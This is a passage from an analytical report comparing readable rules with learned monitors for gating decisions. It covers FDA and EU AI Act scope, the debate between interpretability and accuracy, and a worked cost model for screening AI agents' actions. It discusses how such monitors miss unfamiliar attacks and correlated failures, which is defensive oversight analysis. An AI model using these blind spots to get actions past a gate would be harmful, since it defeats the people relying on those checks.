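Under the fourth condition, a clinician's ability to check the software takes the place of the FDA's own oversight. Of the three regimes, this comes closest to accepting readability in place of evidence. However, the FDA interprets the "basis" for a recommendation as more than the logic that produced it. It recommends that developers give clinicians a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the software, including:

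- the general method, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning;
- the data behind it, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data, and whether the developers kept the data for validation separate;
- the results of clinical studies that tested the algorithm or its recommendations, including groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely.

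The software should also tell the clinician when information about a patient is missing or looks wrong, which addresses part of the input link.

A learned system can meet the fourth condition if its developers disclose enough, but a good accuracy figure is not enough. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and report a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, because clinicians cannot find out exactly which information it uses, whether its training and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced a recommendation.

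These disclosures are limited evidence. The guidance sets no minimum catch rate, and the FDA does not review the validation of software that falls outside device regulation. For software that applies a treatment guideline, much of the evidence may concern the guideline rather than the software. In the FDA's example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and identifies the guidelines it follows and the studies behind them. Those studies could be excellent even if a faulty drug list, like the one behind the cyclosporine alerts, caused the program to misapply the guidelines.

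Warnings about drug interactions and allergies are among the FDA's examples of software that can fall outside device regulation. A doctor who sees such a warning can check its basis and override it, as doctors do with most alerts in some hospitals. But when a rule fails to trigger a needed warning, the doctor has no recommendation to review. Such misses were common in the hospital tests that Classen and colleagues studied. The FDA notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can lead people to do nothing because no system prompted them to act. The review that the fourth condition protects is a much better safeguard against false alarms than against misses.

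The FDA does not accept readability as a safeguard when clinicians have no time to read the rules. Any program that uses patients' information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm is a device, even if its logic is simple. An alarm based on the SIRS criteria would therefore be a device, as would Epic's learned model. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can avoid being regulated as a device if it meets the other conditions. This exemption does not cover programs that predict an event within 24 hours.

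Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, that the agency now considers time pressure under the fourth condition instead of the third. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

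Even with enough time, clinicians may not notice what is wrong, just as people who could see Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' price formula sometimes missed its mistakes. The FDA warns against overloading users with information and advises developers to put the most relevant facts first. It also says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

### The EU's definition of AI

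The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Above all, the system must "infer" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets this exclusion, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

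The shop's $500 rule is almost certainly not AI under these guidelines. The European Commission excludes basic data processing, in which software follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. It also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a hand-written formula.

Readable, deterministic systems can count as AI if they reason from encoded knowledge. The Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which applied rules collected from doctors to a patient's symptoms. FORGE, which derives its verdicts from logical rules, might therefore be an AI system even if people wrote its whole policy.

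How engineers produce a rule may also matter, because the guidelines consider how a system was built as well as how it runs. If a language model compiled a rule from a written policy, as in NOMOS, it is harder to argue that people alone defined it. An identical rule that an engineer wrote by hand would probably be outside the Act. The Commission does not discuss this case, and it rules out automatic classification, so each system needs its own assessment.

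Some of the European Commission's boundaries between AI and other software are difficult to reconcile. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that works by searching. It treats early diagnostic expert systems as AI in one paragraph and refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another, without explaining the difference.

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, criticised the guidelines that the Commission first published in February 2025. In that version, the Commission suggested that many years of established use could indicate that a system does only basic data processing. It also excluded from the definition systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. ICCL called this reasoning "bizarre", since a technique's age has no bearing on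 whether it infers anything. Both passages remain in the July 2025 version. Age and simplicity are also poor guides to harm, because an old, simple formula can decide who receives a welfare payment.

An AI system does not have to be accurate merely because it meets the Act's definition. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The Act originally applied these duties to such uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

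Suppose a benefits office rejects every applicant whose recorded income exceeds a limit, but its database wrongly records student loans as income. The rule will wrongly reject every applicant whose loan pushes them over the limit. If officials wrote the rule by hand, it is probably not an AI system, so the accuracy requirement in Article 15 does not apply. A classifier that wrongly rejected half as many people would probably have to meet it.

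Other laws may still protect these applicants. EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, whatever kind of software makes them. Product-safety laws can also cover readable rules. For example, the EU's medical-device law applies to software with a medical purpose, regardless of how developers built it.

### Whether scope should depend on how a system works

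The US bank guidance and the AI Act both use a system's construction to decide whether it is in scope, but they draw the line in different places. Here is how they would probably treat four versions of a bank's payment monitor:

| Version | US bank guidance | EU definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold written by staff | Outside | Outside |
| Logic engine that chains expert-written rules | Outside | Inside |
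| Classifier trained on past cases | Inside | Inside |
| Language model | Outside | Inside |

There are good reasons to leave simple tools out. A large bank may have thousands of spreadsheets and filters, and fully validating each one would take experts away from the models that could lose it the most money. Before the 2026 revision, according to Orrick, banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. For some rules, there is also nothing to measure except whether they run correctly. If the law requires a report on every cash transaction above a certain amount, a rule that flags exactly those transactions does everything it needs to do.

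A test based on how a system is built is also easy to apply in advance. An engineer usually knows whether a system contains a trained model, but may not know how much harm its errors cause until someone has investigated them. If a law's scope depended on the error rate, companies would have to do much of the validation just to find out whether the law required it. A rule that falls outside one law is usually covered by another, as the benefits office's rule would be.

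The main objection is that people harmed by an error don't care how the system works. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators already have a test that takes harm into account. They advise banks to match their oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on how much business it affects and what it is for. They generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier. A threshold for flagging possible money laundering serves that purpose and may screen millions of payments, so it deserves close attention under the materiality test. But banks apply that test only to models, and the threshold doesn't meet the definition of one.

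A test based on how a system is built can also reward the wrong choice. A company could avoid the AI Act's accuracy duties by replacing a classifier with hand-written rules that make more mistakes. The incentive is weaker for US banks because their guidance is not enforceable. Regulators could reduce the problem by first asking for a rough estimate of harm, such as the number of people affected and the worst plausible loss per error. This estimate needs no validation study, and it would distinguish the shop's $500 rule from a rule that stops someone's welfare payments.

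Under US medical law, the health secretary can bring excluded decision-support software back under device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA notes that this requires notice and a period for public comment. The standard is likely harm, whether the software is readable or learned. However, someone must first collect evidence of danger, and developers of excluded software do not have to submit any to the FDA.

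## Whether readable reasons or a measured record should count for more

In its guidance, the FDA asks developers how their software reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in tests. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which should count for more when only one is available. Some would trust a system with a good measured record even if its logic is unreadable. Others insist on readable logic, at least where a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom.

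### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London defended the first view in 2019 with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for about half a century and are still uncertain why it works. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know most of the relevant causes. Medical knowledge has many more gaps, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works.

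Some treatments have done harm even though anyone could read the reasoning behind them, and it took trials to show that the reasoning was wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed cancer was less likely to return if they removed as much of the breast as possible. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. The $500 rule also depends on a theory, that large refunds are the ones worth blocking, and reading the rule does not test that theory.

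London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the extra errors.

A well-known case complicates this conclusion. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home might have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept them alive. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

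London replied that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which is what it had been trained to predict. The mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die without that care. Hospitals should therefore use such a system only for tasks it has been tested on.

This is a good reply, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ. A test on past patients would not reveal the difference, because the network's low ratings for asthmatic patients were accurate on those patients. Researchers noticed it because another model trained on the same data consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk. London also recommends trials that measure what happens to patients when doctors use the system. Such a trial might also have exposed the problem, but possibly only after some patients had been harmed.

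### Reliable processes and opaque software

London's argument has a counterpart in epistemology, the study of knowledge. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. He later compared such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and the drinker can expect this without knowing how the machine works. A lucky cup from a bad machine gives the drinker no reason to expect another good one.

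*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this view, called reliabilism, to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. Under its "computational reliabilism", a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning.

In Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without being able to show that the process behind it is reliable. That is not enough for an auditor, who has to convince other people. Durán and Formanek therefore also require reasons for thinking that a process is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

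- verification and validation;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
- the record of successes and failures with the techniques used;
- expert knowledge.

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself because an expert's views can be idiosyncratic. By that standard, a safety rule that experts have read and approved but nobody has validated has little support.

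Agreement between models can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other dividing the population into geographical cells. The simulations closely agreed on when infections would peak, which Durán and Formanek treat as a good reason to believe the timing. But both started from exactly the same initial conditions, so an error there could have made both predictions wrong.

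Any single verdict belongs to many groups of verdicts, each with its own error rate. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In Tuzhykov's audit, the message-screening service caught almost nine in ten harmful English messages but fewer than two in three bystanders' reports. An English report from a bystander belongs to both groups, and reliabilism alone does not determine which figure applies. The narrower group is usually the better guide, but if an auditor keeps narrowing it, too few test cases remain to estimate a rate.

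Durán and Formanek, who defend the theory, warn that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine and note that Watson for Oncology, a program that advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen.

The record also depends on who uses the system. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. Its designers built the map for solid sources. An officer who knows this will treat the map with more caution when searching a contaminated laboratory, but the map may mislead one who doesn't. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the software and its user together, and that the required level should rise with the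 harm an error could do.

They also argue that most users will have to depend on independent certifiers, who need some information about how the system works inside, including its main parts, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would not know what kinds of error to look for. Durán and Jongsma make a similar concession. They present their theory as not requiring transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

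A reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups could believe the same prediction. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives "defeasible reasons" to use a system's output, which other evidence can override.

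### Simple models that predict equally well

The best-known case for readable logic is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She first criticises the common compromise of keeping an opaque model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the opaque one perfectly, the opaque one would be unnecessary. If it matches on 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong for the other 10%, and users cannot tell which those are.

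Even if one model gives the same answers as another, it may give the wrong reasons for them. Many US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a score based on them could produce the same pattern.

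Deterministic rules avoid this problem because the condition in the log is the one that produced the verdict. That condition can still be a bad reason for the verdict, as in the case of the customer who is owed $620 for a broken washing machine.

Rudin's second argument is that opaque models are often no more accurate, particularly when the data are structured, with meaningful features such as age or number of previous arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

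Rudin's main example is a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences;
- the person has more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The shorter list also leaves less room for data errors. If staff mistype each factor 1% of the time, independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

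The three conditions look like something an experienced official might write, but an algorithm called CORELS selected them from data. It searched for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The shop could fit its own rules to past refunds this way, but its engineers would have to lower λ or give a missed bad refund more weight than a false alarm. Only 1% of the shop's refunds are bad, so even a perfect rule could lower the error rate by only one point. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm would therefore reject any imperfect rule.

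Rudin's example therefore supports readable rules that have been fitted to data and tested, but not the $500 limit, which the shop's engineers chose without doing either. The example is also limited as evidence against complex learned models. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison is between a public model fitted to data and a secret one designed by experts. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more direct evidence. Its organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but an interpretable model performed just as well.

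Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, and argues that the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists. The argument is also harder to apply to raw text and code, such as the agent skills that Yang and colleagues tested.

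Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. London objects to giving up accuracy, so the objection doesn't apply where the interpretable model is just as accurate. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how often interpretable models match black boxes. Finding out requires testing both kinds of model, and neither position supports relying on a readable rule whose error rate nobody has measured.

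### Reasons that people can contest

A bank that refuses someone a loan may owe them a reason even if the refusal was correct. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) notes that the EU's data-protection regulation mentions a right to an explanation of automated decisions only in its non-binding introductory text.

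A stated reason gives people something to check. Suppose the shop refuses a refund because it exceeds $500. If the shop added two orders together by mistake, the customer can show that neither refund exceeds the limit. A customer told only that a classifier returned a score of 0.83 has nothing comparable to dispute.

The customer with the broken washing machine, by contrast, has no factual error to correct, because the refund really is $620. That customer needs someone with the authority to make an exception. A shop with a classifier could offer the same review by having an employee look at a photograph of the machine and ignore the score. Readable logic makes some appeals easier, but people can also appeal against a system they cannot read.

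Readable logic can also help the person who makes the final decision. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could adjust for it.

These reasons make a strong case on grounds of fairness, but they provide little evidence that a system is sound. Like clinicians' reviews of alerts, appeals can expose false alarms but hardly any misses, because nobody appeals when they receive a refund they weren't owed. Few appeals may also mean that customers have given up.

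People also need to see a rule before they can contest it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over Covid-19 vaccines in which an allocation system put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but the system was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

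Some defenders of transparency argue that it leads to better decisions. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that clinicians who understand how a system reached its recommendation can question it, which benefits their patients. The benefit depends on how often clinicians notice mistakes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see a formula sometimes corrected it less. Explanations from a second model may not help either. According to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, they can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

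A 2025 review of arguments on both sides, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A gate on an AI agent is closer to an autonomous system, since it usually acts before anyone has reviewed the case.

### Public preferences between accuracy and explanation

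Van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing AI. They then chose between three imaginary systems for each of four uses. The first was an expert system that could explain every decision fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second matched a human expert and could explain its decisions partly. The third was a deep-learning system that was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

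| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The fully explainable system, the closest of the three to a deterministic rule, received one vote in the two medical cases combined. Jurors thought a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or the right kidney. For job applicants and offenders, they valued explanations that could help a person do better next time. They also worried more about biased data in those cases.

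The votes are weaker evidence than 36 separate opinions would be, because jurors discussed each case together. On job applicants, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. The kind of witness also varied by case. In the medical cases, jurors heard from people such as a kidney patient waiting for a donor, and in the other two they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters.

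Doctors may feel differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey had no question about whether they would give up any accuracy for it.

Nussberger and colleagues measured how much people value explainable AI in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When asked how important it was that an AI system be explainable or understandable, with no trade-off mentioned, representative samples in the two countries gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. Ratings were higher for high-stakes decisions and for decisions about scarce resources such as vaccines.

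In two of the studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They leaned slightly further towards it when the stakes were high, although high stakes had also made them rate explanations as more important when they didn't have to give up accuracy to get them.

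The slider may exaggerate the preference for accuracy, since hardly anyone would want a system with no accuracy, however well its decisions were explained. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. None of the five uses in these two studies involved criminal justice, where the British jurors cared most about explanations.

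Both research teams measured which systems people would accept, not which are correct. They told participants how accurate each system was, but a patient or an auditor has to rely on a test of accuracy that may not match the conditions of use. The results are more useful for deciding when people should receive an explanation. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which helped fund the juries, drew on them for its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

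## A worked comparison of a readable rule and a more accurate monitor

An auditor who has measured the error rates of a readable rule and a more accurate monitor still has to weigh those rates against the benefits of readable logic. This comparison covers harm but not fairness.

Suppose that an online marketplace runs agents that propose 1,000,000 actions a month, such as refunds and payments to sellers, and that 1,000 of these are dangerous. The company can gate them with a set of readable rules ("the rule") or with a learned monitor. All figures for this company are invented:

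| | Rule | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 300 | 80 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 25.9% | 15.6% |

Replacing the rule with the monitor prevents 220 misses a month and adds 2,997 false alarms. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, the monitor is cheaper when 220R > 2,997, which means R is above about 13.6. If each false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time, the monitor is cheaper when the average miss costs more than about $68.

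This threshold also depends on the base rate. With catch rates c₁ for the rule and c₂ for the monitor, false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, and base rate b, the threshold is

R = (f₂ − f₁)(1 − b) / ((c₂ − c₁)b).

If only 100 actions in a million were dangerous, a miss would have to be about 136 times as bad as a false alarm before the monitor became the better choice, even though neither system's accuracy would have changed.

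### How far the figures can be wrong

Suppose that the company measured the monitor's 92% on 200 dangerous cases, of which it caught 184. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 95%, which moves the threshold to between 12 and 17 false alarms per miss. If the rule's catch rate and both false-alarm rates hold, the monitor is cheaper as long as its catch rate in use stays above 70% + 299.7%/R:

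| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Monitor is cheaper if it catches more than |
|---|---|
| 15 | 90% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 73% |

If a miss costs $100, as much as 20 false alarms, the rule becomes the better choice when the monitor's catch rate falls below 85%. That threshold is just below the confidence interval, so sampling error alone is unlikely to reverse the decision, but a change in the kinds of attack easily could. The scanner skill-vetter caught 93% of malicious skills in one test and about 29% on an unfamiliar benchmark. If the marketplace's monitor also caught only 29% of unfamiliar attacks, its overall catch rate would fall below 85% once such attacks made up about one in nine dangerous actions. The rule might do badly on the same attacks, so the company would have to test both.

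The false-alarm rate can add even more doubt. If the company's 0.5% came from five false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The threshold could then be anywhere from below 1 to about 44 false alarms per miss. Testing 100,000 harmless cases would narrow the interval to about 0.46% to 0.55%.

### The value of repair

People can often see how to correct a readable rule, and the company can estimate how much this helps. Suppose that staff review the rule's misses every month, and that each review removes a fifth of the remaining misses without adding false alarms. After k reviews, the rule misses 300 × 0.8ᵏ dangerous actions a month. The first six reviews reduce this to 240, 192, 154, 123, 98 and 79. The rule then misses about as many as the monitor and still raises far fewer false alarms. If one miss is as harmful as 20 false alarms, the rule's errors do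 less total harm than the monitor's after two reviews.

During the six months of repairs before the rule catches up with the monitor, it misses about 627 more dangerous actions than the monitor would have, but raises 17,982 fewer false alarms. If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm costs $5, the company still saves about $27,000 by keeping the rule, but if a miss costs $500, it loses about $223,000. Engineers may also improve the monitor in the meantime. If retraining removed a tenth of the monitor's misses each month, the rule would need 12 reviews to catch up.

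A steady improvement of one fifth per review is optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command-and-control system. They estimated that the program would run for an average of 289 units of time before failing again after its 40th failure, and 1,054 units after its 130th. But testers needed 3,709 units of running time to get from the 40th failure to the 50th, and 17,879 to get from the 120th to the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

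Repairs can also introduce faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving because each fix is as likely to do harm as good. Reviewers may even change a rule in the wrong direction. Over nine years of maintenance in the public collection of security rules, most of the rules whose exceptions changed became narrower, so they raised alerts in fewer situations.

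The company could check its repair rate by replaying the old and new versions of the rule on dangerous cases that nobody used to write the repair. Suppose the old version misses 60 of 200 such cases and the new one catches 12 of those 60. The estimated repair rate is then 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. The rule would need 11 reviews to match the monitor at the low end of that interval and four at the high end. The company should also replay harmless cases to check for new false alarms, and repeat the exercise over several reviews to see whether the repair rate is falling. It could measure a retrained monitor in the same way, so readability helps mainly with finding and writing the repair.

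### Blocking an action if either system objects

The marketplace could run both systems and block any action that either one flags. A dangerous action then gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.08 = 24 actions a month. If the rule also misses everything the monitor misses, 80 get through, as many as with the monitor alone. The number could be below 24 if each system tends to catch what the other misses.

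Together, the rule and the monitor would raise between 4,995 false alarms, if the monitor also raises all of the rule's, and 6,993, if their false alarms never overlap. If their errors are independent, adding the rule to the monitor prevents 56 misses and creates about 1,988 false alarms, or 35.5 for each miss prevented. This is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but not if it is only as bad as 20. If the misses overlap completely, adding the rule prevents none, so the company gains nothing in either case.

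The two systems' misses probably overlap because some dangerous actions are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half the dangerous actions are crude and half are well disguised. The rule misses 10% of the crude ones and 50% of the disguised ones, while the monitor misses 1% and 15%. The rule still misses 300 actions in total, and the monitor still misses 80. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the number of actions missed by both systems is 500 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 500 × 0.50 × 0.15 = 38, compared with 24 if the misses were independent overall. Littlewood and Strigini use this idea of varying difficulty to explain why separately written programs fail together.

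### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Engineers have long proposed running several versions of a critical program and accepting the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

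The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If they had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs of programs. One Irvine program failed 427 times and one Virginia program failed 2,297 times, and they shared a single failure, about as many as expected if failures were independent (427 × 2,297 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1). But the same Irvine program also failed on all 71 cases where another Virginia program failed, when the expected overlap under independence was 0.03. An auditor who had examined only the first pair might have concluded that it was safe to assume independence.

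About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. They warned that their result came from one small problem and did not mean that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

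AI-written programs also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 cases of shared failure, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Redundancy still helped considerably. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, compared with 131 times for groups of three that voted.

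Using different models helps only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups written entirely by one model achieved less than 30%.

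A rule and a learned monitor differ from each other more than two programs written from the same specification do, so their misses may overlap less. But both may still miss the same case because they read the same false data or inherit the same mistake from the policy, as happened when NOMOS's gate and its scoring rules both prohibited cabin upgrades that the airline allowed.

The marketplace can use the formula that Nogueira and colleagues use to check whether the two systems tend to miss the same cases. If the systems miss F₁ and F₂ of T dangerous cases and their misses are independent, the expected number of shared misses is F₁F₂/T. For 60 and 16 misses on 200 cases, the expected number is 4.8, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Twelve shared misses would therefore be strong evidence of dependence. Five would be consistent with independence, but the 95% interval for the combined system's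 misses would still run from about 11 to 57 a month.

Comparing the two systems' alarms can badly understate how many dangerous actions the monitor misses. If the rule also misses every dangerous action that the monitor misses, the monitor flags all 700 that the rule flags. It then appears to miss nothing, even though 80 other dangerous actions pass both systems. The company can find these 80 only from another source, such as complaints, account reconciliations or planted tests.

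### Failures too rare to find by testing

The comparison so far concerns misses that happen every month. Some failures would be so serious that even one in ten years is too many, such as an agent sending the whole customer database to a criminal. Littlewood and Strigini show how little testing can establish about such events. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system's failure rate, they derive the probability that it will run for a further time t after a time t₀ without failure:

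P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. To have even odds of getting through ten years, or 120 million actions, without this failure, the marketplace would need to test 120 million representative actions without seeing the failure once. The 3/n bound requires a similar amount of testing. In civil aviation, the most serious failures must occur less than about once in a billion hours, and *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the required test at around 115,000 years.

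Simulation can speed up the test. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their review of the argument about 20 years later, that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the answer key are right. They also say they did not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

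This problem affects the rule and the monitor equally if testing is the only evidence. Prior confidence can reduce the testing needed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults can expect about 10n more hours without failure after observing n. The marketplace would then need 12 million test actions instead of 120 million. It could also start with limited use and expand as it runs longer without failures.

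People can gain prior confidence in a short rule through inspection and proof in a way they currently cannot with a large neural network, but that confidence still needs a basis. If a team's previous n rules were all free of critical faults, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will be too. The team would need 18 such rules to justify 95% confidence, and the new rule would have to resemble them. Proof is a stronger basis, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

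Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that developers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. They concede that the checker may also need AI when ordinary software cannot judge the task. Their advice therefore supports using a rule as the outer check only where the rule can recognise the danger.

### Assurance cases and their defeaters

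An auditor needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence: test results, proofs and repair histories. An assurance case does this in a structured argument that a system has some critical property, such as safety. It starts from a top claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a strict version, Assurance 2.0, in which the smaller claims must together establish the one above them.

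The marketplace's top claim might be that its gate keeps losses from bad payments below $50,000 a month. The company could divide this into one claim for each hazard, such as false refund requests, stolen seller accounts and duplicate payments. The argument then also depends on the claim that the list of hazards is complete, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. They suggest supporting it with evidence that someone has diligently carried out an accepted method of hazard analysis, though a diligent analysis can still miss a hazard.

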